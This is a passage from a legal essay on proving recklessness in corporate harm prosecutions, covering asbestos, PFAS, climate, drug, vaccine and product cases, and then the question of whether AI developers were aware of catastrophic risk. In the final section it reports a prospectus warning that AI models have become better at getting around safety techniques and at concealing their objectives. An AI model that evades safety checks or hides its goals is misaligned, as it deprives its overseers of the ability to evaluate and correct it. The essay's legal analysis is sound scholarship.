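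A Turin court convicted Schmidheiny and a Belgian co-defendant in 2012 and sentenced each to 16 years. It found intent of "extremely high intensity" ("elevatissima intensità"), according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Eternit, motivazioni condanne*. An appeal court raised Schmidheiny's sentence to 18 years. In November 2014, Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, annulled the conviction because the time limit for prosecution had expired before the first verdict. According to Blitz Quotidiano's *Eternit, Cassazione*, the court held that the disaster had ended when the factories stopped releasing dust, no later than June 1986, although people were still dying from it.

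Prosecutors then charged him with murdering 392 people, 330 of them local residents and 62 former workers. To prove murder, they had to show at least that he foresaw the deaths and accepted them as a consequence of what he was doing. Much of the evidence went back to 1976, when he called his managers to a meeting in Neuss, Germany, to discuss the dangers of asbestos. The company afterwards prepared a manual on how to answer worried workers, neighbours and journalists. The prosecutors thought this proved that he knew people would die. His lawyers could point out that he had called the meeting to improve safety and had spent money on reducing dust. Il Piccolo's *Eternit Bis, la difesa* (2024) reports that one of his lawyers asked the appeal judges whether a man who took over at 28 could plausibly have willed the tragedy.

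A court in Novara convicted Schmidheiny in 2023 of causing 147 of the deaths, but only through negligence, and sentenced him to 12 years. Legato (2023) reports in *La sentenza Eternit* that the judges' written reasons ran to 1,120 pages. They found that he was well aware of the problem with the dust. They called this conscious negligence, meaning that he foresaw the harm but trusted that it wouldn't happen.

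The Turin and Novara judges disagreed about whether the defendant had accepted the consequences, but both thought he was aware of the danger. Under the Model Penal Code, that disagreement would matter less, because a person who knowingly runs a risk of causing death can be reckless whether he accepts that outcome or hopes to avoid it.

In April 2025, an appeal court cut the sentence to nine and a half years, and by then acquittals and time limits had reduced the number of victims in the case to 91. The Court of Cassation annulled that conviction too on 10 November 2026. It ordered a new appeal over 66 of the victims and declared the other 25 cases out of time, according to Il Post's *La Cassazione ha disposto un nuovo appello per l'industriale svizzero Stephan Schmidheiny* (2026). The court hasn't yet published its reasons. People on the victims' side told La Provincia Pavese that they would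 have to argue causation again (*Eternit Bis, doccia fredda della Cassazione sulle vittime dell’amianto di Casale Monferrato*).

Asbestos is known to kill, but causation is still hard to prove here because the diseases take decades to develop. Suppose a woman breathed the dust from 1950 until 1986 and died of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, in 2012. Schmidheiny was in charge for only about the last ten years of her exposure. If the earlier dust had already made the cancer inevitable, the dust from his years killed her only if it made the cancer come sooner. Zirulia notes that experts dispute whether continued exposure does this.

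When the prosecutors charged a danger to the public, they largely avoided the problem of causation, but the limitation period started when the factory closed. Charging homicide gave them a new limitation period for each death, but they had to prove what caused it. A legislature that wants to punish people for creating slow-acting dangers should probably start the limitation period when someone could first have discovered the danger.

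### Why did prosecutors succeed against Miteni?

Miteni and its predecessors made PFAS, a family of very long-lasting industrial chemicals, at a plant in Trissino, near Vicenza, from the late 1960s. In 2013, investigators found the chemicals in the groundwater and drinking water of an area with about 350,000 residents. On 26 June 2025, a Vicenza court convicted 11 of 15 former managers of offences that included intentionally poisoning water. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *PFAS Contamination Case in Veneto*, the sentences ranged from two years and eight months to seventeen and a half years, and totalled 141 years.

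The science was less settled than in the asbestos cases. Researchers have linked PFAS to cancers and thyroid disease, but they know much less about how many people a given dose will harm, and most of the evidence appeared after the plant had been running for decades. There was also an argument about whether anyone could have detected the chemicals at the time. Mondaq's *Italian Court Sentences 11 Over Crimes Related to PFAS Contamination* reports trial evidence that the company had known since the 1990s that PFAS were toxic and built up in the body.

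The company's own tests were also important. A report by an Italian parliamentary commission, published by the Camera dei deputati, describes studies Miteni did of its site between 1999 and 2009. Police concluded from them that the company already knew it had polluted the soil and groundwater when it belonged to Mitsubishi. The two kinds of evidence were useful together because a manager who knows a chemical is toxic may think it is safely contained in the factory, while someone who knows it has leaked may think it is harmless.

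Prosecutors also had an easier offence to prove than those in Casale did. They had to show that the managers had intentionally contaminated the water, but not that the managers had accepted anyone's death or that the water had killed any particular person. Uncertainty about the exact health effects was therefore less of an obstacle.

The convictions are not final, and there is no sign of a ruling on appeal. Telenuovo's *Class action per il risarcimento da Pfas e per la bonifica* (2026), a November 2026 report on plans for a class action by people exposed to the chemicals, mentions only the 2025 verdicts.

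### Doubt that the defendant helped to create

Companies that know about a danger sometimes pay to make other people less sure of it. A tobacco executive wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". The Global Climate Coalition was a lobby group that included oil companies. In 1995, its advisers wrote in a draft paper for its members that the basic science of the greenhouse effect was well established and the sceptics' alternative theories were unconvincing. The coalition kept emphasising uncertainty in public.

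A company can easily produce doubt even with honest scientists. Suppose a chemical is harmful, and each small study of it has a 20% chance of missing the harm. A company that pays for ten such studies has about an 89% chance of getting at least one reassuring result. It can publish that one and withhold the alarming ones.

If an executive promoted doubts he never held, they shouldn't help his defence at all. Even on the belief-centred view, which otherwise favours optimists, a court would judge him by what he actually thought, and *SuperValu* supports that approach. On the evidence-centred view, a court should consider the ten studies together, including the unpublished ones.

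The harder case is an executive who starts a campaign to deny a danger and, before anyone dies, comes to believe it himself. Under Stark's test, he would not be reckless for what he does once he sincerely thinks there is no danger. But he knew about the danger when he ordered the campaign, and he could foresee that it would delay precautions. A prosecutor could charge him for that earlier decision instead, as long as it contributed to the harm and the time limit for prosecution hadn't expired.

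Courts would need to be careful with this argument, because a company may also pay for sceptical research that turns out to be right. The important question is whether the company concealed results or claimed more confidence than it had. A developer does not manufacture doubt by agreeing with academics who are sceptical about AI takeover, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, whose arguments a court could assess without asking who paid for them.

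### Could prosecutors charge oil companies with homicide?

In *Climate Homicide* (2024), David Arkush, who works for the campaign group Public Citizen, and the law professor Donald Braman argue that American prosecutors could charge oil companies over deaths from climate change. They think the facts could support every homicide charge short of first-degree murder, including reckless manslaughter.

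Their case for awareness rests largely on the companies' own forecasts. In 1981, an Exxon scientist warned in an internal memo that it was "distinctly possible" that warming would eventually be catastrophic for a substantial fraction of humanity. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared forecasts that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with what happened later. They judged 63% to 83% of the forecasts accurate. On average, the forecasts predicted about 0.2°C of warming per decade.

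Awareness depends less on whether the forecasts were accurate than on how much confidence the executives had in them at the time. TEPCO's wave estimate was also roughly right, and that didn't lead to any convictions. But Exxon's scientists agreed with most of the outside experts, and the company couldn't plausibly say it thought the risk was zero. Awareness is the strongest part of Arkush and Braman's argument.

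Causation is the weakest part of a case against Exxon over heatwave deaths. Exxon and its successor account for roughly 3% of industrial carbon dioxide emissions since the nineteenth century, even counting the fuel their customers burned. Without 3% of the roughly 1.3°C of warming, the world would be about 0.04°C cooler. A prosecutor would have to persuade a jury that a particular person who died in a heatwave would have survived at that slightly lower temperature. Over thousands of deaths, 0.04°C probably made the difference for some people, but nobody can say which. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court considered a law that lengthens a sentence when a death "results from" a drug, and refused to apply it where the drug was merely one contributor.

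Arkush and Braman reply that a defendant needn't be the only cause of a death, and that prosecutors could charge companies for what they did together. The Supreme Court's reading of a federal drug law does not bind state courts, and some of them accept a substantial contribution as a cause. But the companies' contributions would have to be added together, which is fairer if the companies acted together, for instance in misleading the public, than if they only sold the same product.

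Critics also say that the risk was justified, because oil heated homes and kept ambulances running while there was no adequate substitute. This defense is strong against a charge based on selling oil but weak against one based on deceiving people about what oil does, because these benefits didn't depend on the deception. But the less the case relies on selling oil, the harder it is to prove causation. A prosecutor would have to show that if the companies had been honest, governments and consumers would have burned less oil, early enough to save the person who died.

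The remaining objection rests on fair notice, the principle that people must be able to tell in advance what is criminal. Governments licensed the wells, taxed the oil and sometimes subsidised it. Arkush and Braman can answer that homicide laws have never listed every method of killing. That answer is persuasive for fraud but much less so for ordinary fuel sales, because a company in 1990 would have had little reason to think that a legal sale to a willing customer was manslaughter.

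### Would a crime of ecocide be clearer?

In June 2021, an independent panel of lawyers convened by the Stop Ecocide Foundation proposed making ecocide an international crime. The panel defined ecocide as "unlawful or wanton acts" committed by someone who knows the acts have a substantial likelihood of causing severe environmental damage that is either widespread or long-term. The panel defined "wanton" as "with reckless disregard for damage which would be clearly excessive" compared with the expected social and economic benefits.

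The definition avoids some of the problems in the other cases. Because it is a form of endangerment offence, a prosecutor wouldn't have to prove that the damage happened or connect it to anyone's death. The definition also allows for justification, since a polluter whose conduct is lawful is guilty only if the damage would be out of proportion to the benefits. That limit doesn't apply to a polluter who breaks the law, who can be guilty without being wanton.

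The panel's standard is still more generous to defendants than the Model Penal Code in two respects. Because the damage must be "clearly excessive", the standard may not cover damage that outweighs the benefits only slightly. And "substantial likelihood" seems to refer to probability alone, so a court could acquit someone who knowingly ran a 1% risk of ruining an ocean. The standard is less demanding than the usual rule for international crimes, which requires awareness that a result will follow in the ordinary course of events, but it would probably still exclude a small chance of an enormous disaster.

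The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller has objected that the test lets people destroy the environment if humans benefit enough. That would be a serious flaw if the aim were to protect nature for its own sake. For disputed risks, the knowledge requirement is a bigger problem, because a defendant who sincerely sides with the sceptics does not know of a substantial likelihood of harm, even if he should. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed adding ecocide to the International Criminal Court's statute in September 2024, but the panel's definition binds nobody unless countries adopt it.

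### Which evidence established awareness?

Almost every kind of evidence in these cases has an innocent explanation, and some of the explanations are good.

| Evidence | Where it mattered | The defendant's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own tests and medical records | Miteni | We were looking for a problem so that we could fix it |
| A meeting or briefing about the danger | Eternit, Flint | Nobody could tell us the cause or the size of the risk |
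| Internal forecasts | Oil companies | These were some scientists' views, not the company's |
| Private statements that contradict public ones | Oil lobby groups | Different people wrote them |
| Remarks about deaths or their cost | Grace, Flint | They show bad taste, not what we knew |

The most convincing proof, as at Miteni, showed that the defendants knew about the hazard and knew that people were exposed to it. Prosecutors can use everything in a company's files to indict the company, but to imprison a particular manager, they have to show that she received and understood the relevant documents.

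None of this evidence had to include a probability estimate. A manager who knows that asbestos dust is blowing through a town is aware of a substantial risk even if he has never put a percentage on it. When experts dispute a risk, a memo with the words "this could be dangerous" proves much less, because nearly everyone in the field could have written it. A prosecutor would want to know how likely the memo's author thought the danger was, and whether the people in charge agreed.

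A company's spending to protect itself can help show that it was aware of a danger. In 1989, Shell was redesigning a North Sea gas platform to stand a metre or two higher because it expected the sea to rise over the platform's lifetime. It is harder for an executive to dismiss a forecast as one scientist's opinion after paying for a taller platform because of it.

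## What do prosecutions over drugs and other products show about disputed science?

People who buy drugs, sprays and cars usually rely on the maker to tell them about the dangers. When a product hurts someone, a court may have to decide whether the product caused the harm, whether the company knew that it might, and whether the company hid what it knew. The answers can differ, because a company can harm its customers without knowing of any danger, or conceal a worrying test of a product that later proves harmless. Recklessness depends mainly on what the company knew, but concealment is good evidence of knowledge, since people rarely hide a danger they are unaware of.

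### Why did the thalidomide trial end without a verdict?

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957. When women took it early in pregnancy, it could severely damage the fetus. According to dpa Picture-Alliance's *Thalidomide*, the drug caused severe malformations in around 10,000 children worldwide, many of whom died. Seven of the company's executives went on trial in Alsdorf, near Aachen, on 27 May 1968. The charges included negligent homicide, negligent bodily injury and wilful bodily injury.

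Time's *Thalidomide on Trial* reported that prosecutors planned to prove first that thalidomide had caused the damage, and then that Grünenthal's executives were knowingly responsible and negligent. At the start of the trial, The Sydney Morning Herald listed the allegations that the company had tested the drug badly, advertised it as safe and dismissed reports of bad reactions. Proving knowledge and negligence was complicated because the drug did two kinds of damage, which the company learned about at different times. Doctors had been telling Grünenthal since 1959 about nerve injuries, which affected thousands of adults. But the warning about birth defects came only in November 1961, when a paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, telephoned the company. Grünenthal withdrew the drug later that month.

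An executive who ignored the reports of nerve damage could easily be reckless about further nerve damage. It is harder to say that he was reckless about birth defects, which nobody had yet reported. A prosecutor could reply that someone who knows a drug is more toxic than expected, and has never tested it in pregnancy, knows enough to stop telling pregnant women it is safe. That seems right, but a court might well demand more if it followed *Warner-Lambert*, where New York judges wanted proof that the defendants foresaw what set off the explosion.

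The German judges never decided this. They stopped the trial on 18 December 1970, some months after Grünenthal had agreed to pay the victims 100 million marks. Sources disagree about why. DW reports that the executives' guilt was impossible to establish, while BRF, a Belgian broadcaster, says the court considered their guilt minor. World Socialist Web Site (2012) gives the same reason as BRF and adds that the court saw no public interest in a conviction. If the prosecutor agrees, German law lets a court drop a case because of minor guilt and a lack of public interest, without acquitting the defendants or finding them guilty.

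"Minor" describes the defendants' personal fault, not the size of the harm to thousands of injured children. The judges said they were convinced that thalidomide had caused the malformations, but they left open what the executives knew and hid. History News Network's *Documents raise fresh questions about thalidomide criminal trial* reports that a British charity for victims later found papers that cast doubt on how and why the trial ended.

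### Can a court find causation when nobody can explain it?

In late 1980, people who had used a German company's leather sprays began to report coughing, fever and trouble breathing. Doctors often found fluid in the patients' lungs, and some patients needed intensive care. According to the *Lederspray-Urteil* (1990), a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), the company looked for the cause but found no manufacturing fault. It removed the silicone oil from the sprays and went back to a previous supplier of resin, but people kept getting ill.

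At a special meeting on 12 May 1981, the chief chemist told the managing directors that tests had found no sign that the sprays were toxic, so there was no reason for a recall. The directors agreed to commission outside research and improve the warnings on the cans, and to consider a recall only if the research found a "genuine product defect" or a "demonstrable consumer risk". The company recalled the sprays in September 1983, after federal health officials intervened. By then the sprays had injured at least 38 more people.

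Nobody identified the harmful substance in the sprays. The Federal Court still upheld the convictions of four managers, because a court can find that a product caused an injury without knowing which ingredient did it, provided it can rule out the other possible causes. A court can likewise find that faulty brakes caused a crash without knowing which part failed, if it can rule out ice and a drunk driver. In the spray case, patients had fallen ill and recovered in similar ways, and the sprays had caused similar lung damage in animals.

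The courts considered the managers' knowledge separately and treated the meeting as the turning point. They convicted the managers only of negligence for four injuries before it, but found conditional intent for the 38 afterwards, meaning that the managers foresaw that more people might get hurt and accepted it. An American court could call that recklessness. The managers had insisted on an explanation of the harm before they would act on the evidence of it, but the Bundesgerichtshof held that they could not delay the recall until they had one.

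The court also held that the managers couldn't rely on the health authorities' view that lesser measures were enough. This is stricter than the Japanese courts were with TEPCO's executives, although in this case customers were already in hospital. A manager also couldn't escape liability by arguing that the others would have outvoted him. That argument resembles an AI developer's claim that a rival would release the same model anyway, but only to a degree, because the managers shared one duty within one group of companies. The court accepted that a recall might be unnecessary if the harm were slight and the recall might ruin the company, but these sprays made up only about 6 to 8% of sales.

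The Federal Court acquitted the chief chemist, but the managers who followed his advice fared worse. An expert's reassurance is a weak defence for managers who have received complaints that contradict it.

### What if the scientists disagree?

The evidence was weaker in a later case about wood preservatives containing the pesticides pentachlorophenol and lindane. People had painted the preservatives onto indoor walls and beams, where they gave off small amounts of vapour for years. Micklitz (1989), in *Holzschutzmittelprozesse*, still described the harm as suspected, though the industry had by then switched to other ingredients.

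A Frankfurt court convicted two managers in 1993 of negligently injuring 29 people with wood preservative. The Bundesgerichtshof's *BGH 2 StR 221/94* (1995) reports that the residents had been healthy before they moved into treated homes or applied the preservative themselves. Their general health improved once they left or removed it, and pets and plants did better too. But toxicologists disagreed about whether such low doses could cause the residents' many symptoms, and the defence argued that a judge may not find causation while the scientific question remains open.

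The Federal Court disagreed. A criminal court needs to be sure beyond reasonable doubt about the case in front of it, which is different from establishing a law of nature. It may use disputed research along with the other evidence, but it must then set out the arguments on both sides and explain why it prefers one, so that a higher court can check its reasoning.

The Frankfurt judges hadn't done this. They had relied heavily on a kidney specialist's theory about the immune system and dismissed an immunologist's criticism without explaining why the kidney specialist knew better. The kidney specialist had also written to the prosecutors before the trial, urging them not to give up and offering to help. The Federal Court overturned the convictions for both reasons and ordered a new trial. The case ended the following year without a verdict, after the managers agreed to make payments.

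The Bundesgerichtshof agreed with the Frankfurt judges that the managers had acted without intent. The managers had believed the preservatives were harmless, and scientists had told them so. At most they were negligent, because they had access to a large company's laboratories and should have noticed that almost nobody had studied long exposure to low doses. Scientists who doubted the danger could therefore protect the managers from a charge of intent and still leave them open to one of negligence. Recklessness in the American sense would also be hard to prove, since the managers apparently saw no risk.

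The Federal Court added, unconvincingly, that even if the managers had seriously considered that people might get hurt, they had probably trusted that it wouldn't happen, because they had a strong interest in avoiding scandal and lawsuits. Almost every company has that interest, and it gives managers a reason to avoid looking too closely at complaints as well as a reason to make products safe.

In both German cases, the judges started with people who were already sick and reasoned back to the cause. The rulings are therefore not much help before anyone has been hurt, because a catastrophe that has never happened has no victims to examine.

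### What did Servier know about Mediator?

The French company Servier sold the drug Mediator from 1976 until 2009. It was officially for diabetes and other metabolic disorders, but many doctors prescribed it for weight loss. The drug could damage heart valves and raise blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, both of which can be fatal.

Servier's scientists had set out in the 1960s to find a new derivative of fenfluramine, one of the company's appetite suppressants. The body turns both the new drug and fenfluramine into the same substance, norfenfluramine. Prescrire International's *Mediator° disaster* (2024) publishes extracts from the 2023 appeal judgment, where the judges found that Servier decided in 1969 to stop calling the new drug an appetite suppressant. Servier's application for approval left out studies that explicitly showed the drug suppressed appetite.

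The warnings became more specific over time. From 1989, some patients reported to have the lung condition were on Mediator, but they were also taking other drugs. In 1993, a study showed that normal doses of Mediator and fenfluramine produced the same levels of norfenfluramine in the blood. The judges found that Servier fully understood the fenfluramine family's danger to the lungs by 1995 at the latest, and to heart valves by 1997. In 1999, doctors reported two cases in patients who had taken only Mediator.

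The judges found that Servier should have warned the regulator, doctors and patients about the danger to the lungs from 1995 and to heart valves from 1997, and that the cases in 1999 should have made withdrawal inevitable. When the duty to warn began, there was no known patient whose illness only Mediator could explain. Servier was aware of the danger because of evidence about closely related drugs, much as our driver would have reason to worry if the manufacturer recalled another model with the same brakes.

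The company's lawyer gave a different account in a civil case, saying that there had been no warning signal or proven risk before 2009, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Mediator la responsabilité civile de Servier confirmée*. But the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, later held in that litigation that Servier had to inform patients and doctors of a suspicion if it was seriously documented, as Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Mediator la justice valide définitivement la responsabilité civile de Servier* reports.

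Jean-Philippe Seta, formerly Servier's second-in-command, offered a better defence at his criminal appeal. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Procès en appel du Mediator* reports that he admitted a severe error in assessing the risk but denied wanting to hide it. An honest error would be negligence, not recklessness. But his account is difficult to reconcile with the appeal judges' finding that expert reports in the original application had included results from several studies with the references to appetite suppression removed.

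### The two Mediator judgments

In March 2021, a Paris court convicted Servier and Seta of aggravated deception and of causing death and injury unintentionally. It fined Servier 2.7 million euros and gave Seta a four-year suspended sentence. According to Prescrire International's *France's Mediator° trial* (2021), the court also fined the French drug regulator 303,000 euros for negligence, because by September 1998 the regulator had enough information to withdraw the drug. Servier had kept so much from the regulator that it couldn't fairly use the regulator's inaction as evidence that the drug had seemed safe.

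The appeal court upheld the convictions of Servier and Seta in December 2023. It also reversed the first court by finding the company guilty of obtaining its marketing approvals improperly and of defrauding health insurers. The fines were about 9.2 million euros, and the main repayment to the insurers was 415.6 million (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2023). The court ordered Seta to serve one year of his four-year sentence at home with an electronic tag. Servier and Seta appealed again, according to Prescrire's *Mediator° trial appeal*.

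Estimates of the deaths range from several hundred to about two thousand. The Court of Cassation said in an earlier ruling, quoted in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Mediator Servier débouté par la Cour de cassation*, that a statistical estimate of deaths was not decisive for the deception charge. A company can deceive patients about a risk whether or not the drug injures them. Deception is therefore much easier to prove than homicide when experts dispute how much harm a product does.

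Neither court found that Servier had deliberately breached a specific safety duty, which would have made the homicide charge more serious. This aggravating factor is probably the closest thing in French homicide law to recklessness, but it requires the breach of a particular rule laid down by law, not just of a general duty to be careful. Its absence is therefore consistent with the findings about what Servier knew of the danger. The American offence of knowing endangerment has a similar requirement.

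### Did Dengvaxia kill anyone?

In April 2016, the Philippines began vaccinating schoolchildren against dengue with Dengvaxia, a vaccine made by the French company Sanofi. More than 800,000 children received it. In November 2017, Sanofi announced that the vaccine could make a later case of dengue more severe in people who had not been infected before vaccination. A second dengue infection is often more dangerous than the first, and the vaccine may act like a first infection in a child who has never had one.

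Sanofi's reanalysis of its trials, published in 2018, estimated how many children aged 9 to 16 would go to hospital with dengue within five years.

| Had the child already had dengue? | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| No | 1.57% | 1.09% |
| Yes | 0.38% | 1.88% |

If 15% of the schoolchildren had never had dengue, the vaccine would cause fewer than one extra hospitalisation for every 1,000 children vaccinated and prevent about 13. The programme could benefit children overall and still harm some of them, and nobody had tested the children first to find out who had already had dengue.

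These figures show at most that the vaccine could cause severe dengue, not that it had killed a particular child. The increase among uninfected children in this age group was statistically significant only when Sanofi included younger children. The government's Public Attorney's Office examined the bodies of dead children and blamed the vaccine for bleeding and swollen organs, but other doctors criticised its methods. A panel at the Philippine General Hospital reviewed 14 deaths and concluded that three of the children had died of dengue despite vaccination, but this may only mean that the vaccine had failed to protect them. Some deaths would also have followed vaccination by coincidence. If one child in 2,000 dies each year from any cause, about 400 of 800,000 children would die within a year without any vaccine.

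The evidence of awareness was stronger than the evidence of causation. By 2015, Sanofi's trials had found more hospital admissions among the youngest vaccinated children, and the company sought approval only for people aged nine and over. In 2016, the dengue specialist Scott Halstead warned that the problem might be a lack of previous infection, not age. Sanofi and the health officials had reason to suspect a risk. But Halstead had published his warning, and Sanofi announced the later finding itself, so a charge of concealment would have been much weaker than the one against Servier.

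In 2019, prosecutors at the Philippine Department of Justice found enough evidence to charge the former health secretary Janette Garin, other officials and several Sanofi executives with reckless imprudence resulting in homicide. This offence punishes an "inexcusable lack of precaution" and, despite its name, doesn't require awareness of a risk, so it is closer to gross negligence than to recklessness. In early 2025, the department reversed that finding for Garin and other former officials because the evidence did not establish that the vaccine had caused the deaths.

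Prosecutors would have had a more plausible case if they had asked whether officials should have tested children for past infection or warned their parents. They wouldn't have had to prove what killed each child, though failing to test or warn still might not have been a crime. In one survey, the share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines are important fell from 93% in 2015 to 32% in 2018. The dispute over Dengvaxia probably caused much of the fall, which is a reason for prosecutors to be careful about announcing causes they can't prove.

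### What did the Pinto jury decide?

In August 1978, a van rear-ended a Ford Pinto on an Indiana highway, and the car burst into flames, killing the three teenagers inside. An Indiana grand jury charged Ford with reckless homicide, on the theory that it knew the fuel tank was dangerously vulnerable in a rear collision. Engineers could test the tank by crashing cars, so the science was much less uncertain than it was for Dengvaxia.

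Ford had built the car in 1973, before Indiana's reckless homicide law applied, so prosecutors had to focus on the company's failure to warn owners or repair their cars in the 41 days before the crash. Ford had already announced a recall in June. The judge excluded most of the internal documents, many of which concerned earlier models. Ford's lawyers argued that the van had been going so fast that other small cars would have burned too.

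The jury acquitted Ford in March 1980. It may have doubted that the design caused the deaths, or it may have thought that Ford was doing enough to recall the cars in the summer of 1978. Jurors could have reached either conclusion while believing that Ford had known for years that the tank was dangerous. As in the Grace asbestos trial, the verdict is therefore little evidence of whether the company was aware of the risk.

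### Does a warning have to be statistically significant?

A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce it, usually less than one time in twenty. Companies sometimes argue that they had no reason to act until the evidence of a danger met this standard. But a trial can be too small to detect a rare danger. If a drug seriously injures one user in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of producing even one such injury.

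In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a civil securities fraud case, the US Supreme Court rejected the argument. Matrixx sold Zicam, a cold remedy applied inside the nose. Doctors had told the company about at least ten users who lost their sense of smell. In 2004, after the press reported lawsuits over the problem, Matrixx called the idea that Zicam was responsible "completely unfounded and misleading". It also implied that studies had ruled this out, although the shareholders suing it alleged that the company had done none.

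Matrixx replied that investors didn't need to know about so few reports, because they weren't statistically significant. The justices unanimously disagreed. Doctors and regulators often act on weaker evidence. They look at how serious the harm is, whether it began soon after people took the drug, and whether there is a plausible biological explanation. A reasonable investor might therefore care about such evidence too.

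The ruling doesn't make every complaint important, since millions of people take cold remedies and some of them will lose their sense of smell for other reasons. The Court decided only that the shareholders' claim could go ahead, not that Zicam had harmed anyone, and it assumed without deciding that recklessness is enough for this kind of fraud. But the reasoning fits criminal recklessness well. Someone can be aware of a substantial risk without having proof of it, and the lack of a statistically significant result is a poor excuse for a company that never ran a study large enough to produce one.

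### When can executives be guilty without knowing?

American food and drug law sometimes doesn't require prosecutors to prove awareness. Under the Park doctrine, a court can convict an executive of a minor offence if the company broke certain rules and the executive had the authority to prevent or correct the violation but didn't. The maximum sentence is usually a year in prison. For the more serious version of the offence, prosecutors must prove either intent to defraud or mislead, or an earlier conviction.

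John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found signs of rats in a company warehouse in Baltimore, wrote to him about it, and found more on their next visit. Park said he had left the problem to reliable subordinates. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1975, along with fines totalling $250. An executive can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation, but not merely by showing that he had delegated responsibility for preventing it. Park knew about the problem, but an executive can be convicted under the same rule without knowing of the violation.

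A harder test of the doctrine came after eggs from Jack and Peter DeCoster's Iowa company caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010. The DeCosters pleaded guilty, and prosecutors accepted that they hadn't known the eggs were contaminated. An appeals court still upheld their three-month prison sentences in 2016, by two votes to one. One of the judges in the majority thought the sentences were fair only because the DeCosters had been negligent.

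The doctrine can also apply to executives when others in the company did the deceiving. In 2007, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin admitted that some of its employees had fraudulently marketed the drug as less addictive than other painkillers. Three executives pleaded guilty to the minor offence without admitting that they knew about the fraud.

This makes prosecution much easier when managers keep themselves ignorant, but it helps less when the science is disputed. Prosecutors must still prove that the company sold contaminated food, mislabelled a drug or broke some other rule. Rats in a warehouse and salmonella in eggs are straightforward violations. If experts disagree about whether a product is dangerous at all, and no rule forbids selling it, the executive may have no violation to answer for.

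## What would prove that an AI developer was aware of a risk?

The leaders of the largest AI companies have said in public that AI could wipe out humanity, so it seems a prosecutor could use press reports to prove they were aware of the risk. Servier, by contrast, kept much of what it knew about its drug Mediator to itself, and investigators had to piece it together years later.

Defendants must be aware of the risk their own conduct creates. A driver who says that traffic kills more than a million people a year hasn't admitted that she knew her brakes were faulty.

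### What have the companies' leaders admitted?

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all signed it. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* treats their signatures as recognition of the risk. The signatures do at least mean that none of the three could now plausibly say the idea had never occurred to them.

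The statement gives no probability, though, and doesn't specify whose model would do the damage. An executive could have signed it because he trusted his own company and feared its rivals. The statement is also more than three years old, and a court needs to know what a defendant believed when he acted.

Published probabilities are more informative. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) quotes him as adding that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

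An executive would have a poor defence if he said that his estimate of a risk was only a guess, because a guess is still a belief about the risk. A man who guesses that a gun has a one in ten chance of being loaded would be reckless to point it at someone and pull the trigger.

The executive might instead say that the number was promotional. Axios mentions critics who think the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favour them. If he never believed his own figure, the figure doesn't show that he was aware of a risk. But to use this defence, he would have to tell a jury that he had misled the public about whether his product might kill people.

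His best reply is that the number covers the whole industry. Suppose he sees a 10% chance of extinction over ten years, and the industry releases 100 frontier models in that time. If every model carried the same risk, each release would have about a 0.1% chance of ending humanity, or eight million expected deaths. That would be a substantial risk under any test that considers the number of deaths.

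However, hardly anyone thinks the risk is spread evenly across models. Hubinger stressed that the risk from current models is low, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Like Christiano, he worries about superintelligence that AI systems help to build. He could consistently believe that the next ninety models are harmless and that nearly all of the 10% risk comes from a model nobody has built yet.

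### Is a prospectus a confession?

Anthropic published the prospectus for its planned share sale on 26 October 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages cover risks to investors. In those pages, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers build and run it without enough safeguards and oversight.

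A company's warning to investors about a risk proves less than its wording suggests. American companies must disclose such risks, and shareholders can sue over omissions, so lawyers tend to list everything that could go wrong. For example, a company may mention earthquakes in its prospectus without expecting one.

Anthropic's comments on its own models are harder to dismiss as routine. Nolan reports that the company warned its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. Ortutay quotes another warning, that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Anthropic also told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident, so its directors would find it hard to claim later that they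 did not know how large the harm could be.

These passages are good evidence that Anthropic knew its tests might miss a dangerous model. They aren't evidence that it thought it had one.

### Are general warnings close to an admission?

The best argument that general warnings prove awareness is that the companies' leaders are describing their own project. Hubinger fears AI that builds better AI, and Anthropic told investors that its models increasingly perform its research, including its safety research. If a prosecutor charges a company with pursuing self-improving AI, rather than with releasing a particular model, a general warning about self-improving AI addresses the very conduct charged.

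Suppose a bus driver knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead on a foggy road. She could truthfully say of almost every yard that it was probably safe, but this is no defence to taking forty passengers along it.

The best counterargument is that almost every industry knows in general that its products may kill. Carmakers know that people will die in their cars, and this alone is not generally considered reckless. In *Warner-Lambert*, the company knew that its own factory was full of explosive dust, and that was not enough for a homicide charge. The heads of the AI companies have not said that any of their existing models is a comparable hazard, so their statements show less knowledge of a specific danger than the company had in that case.

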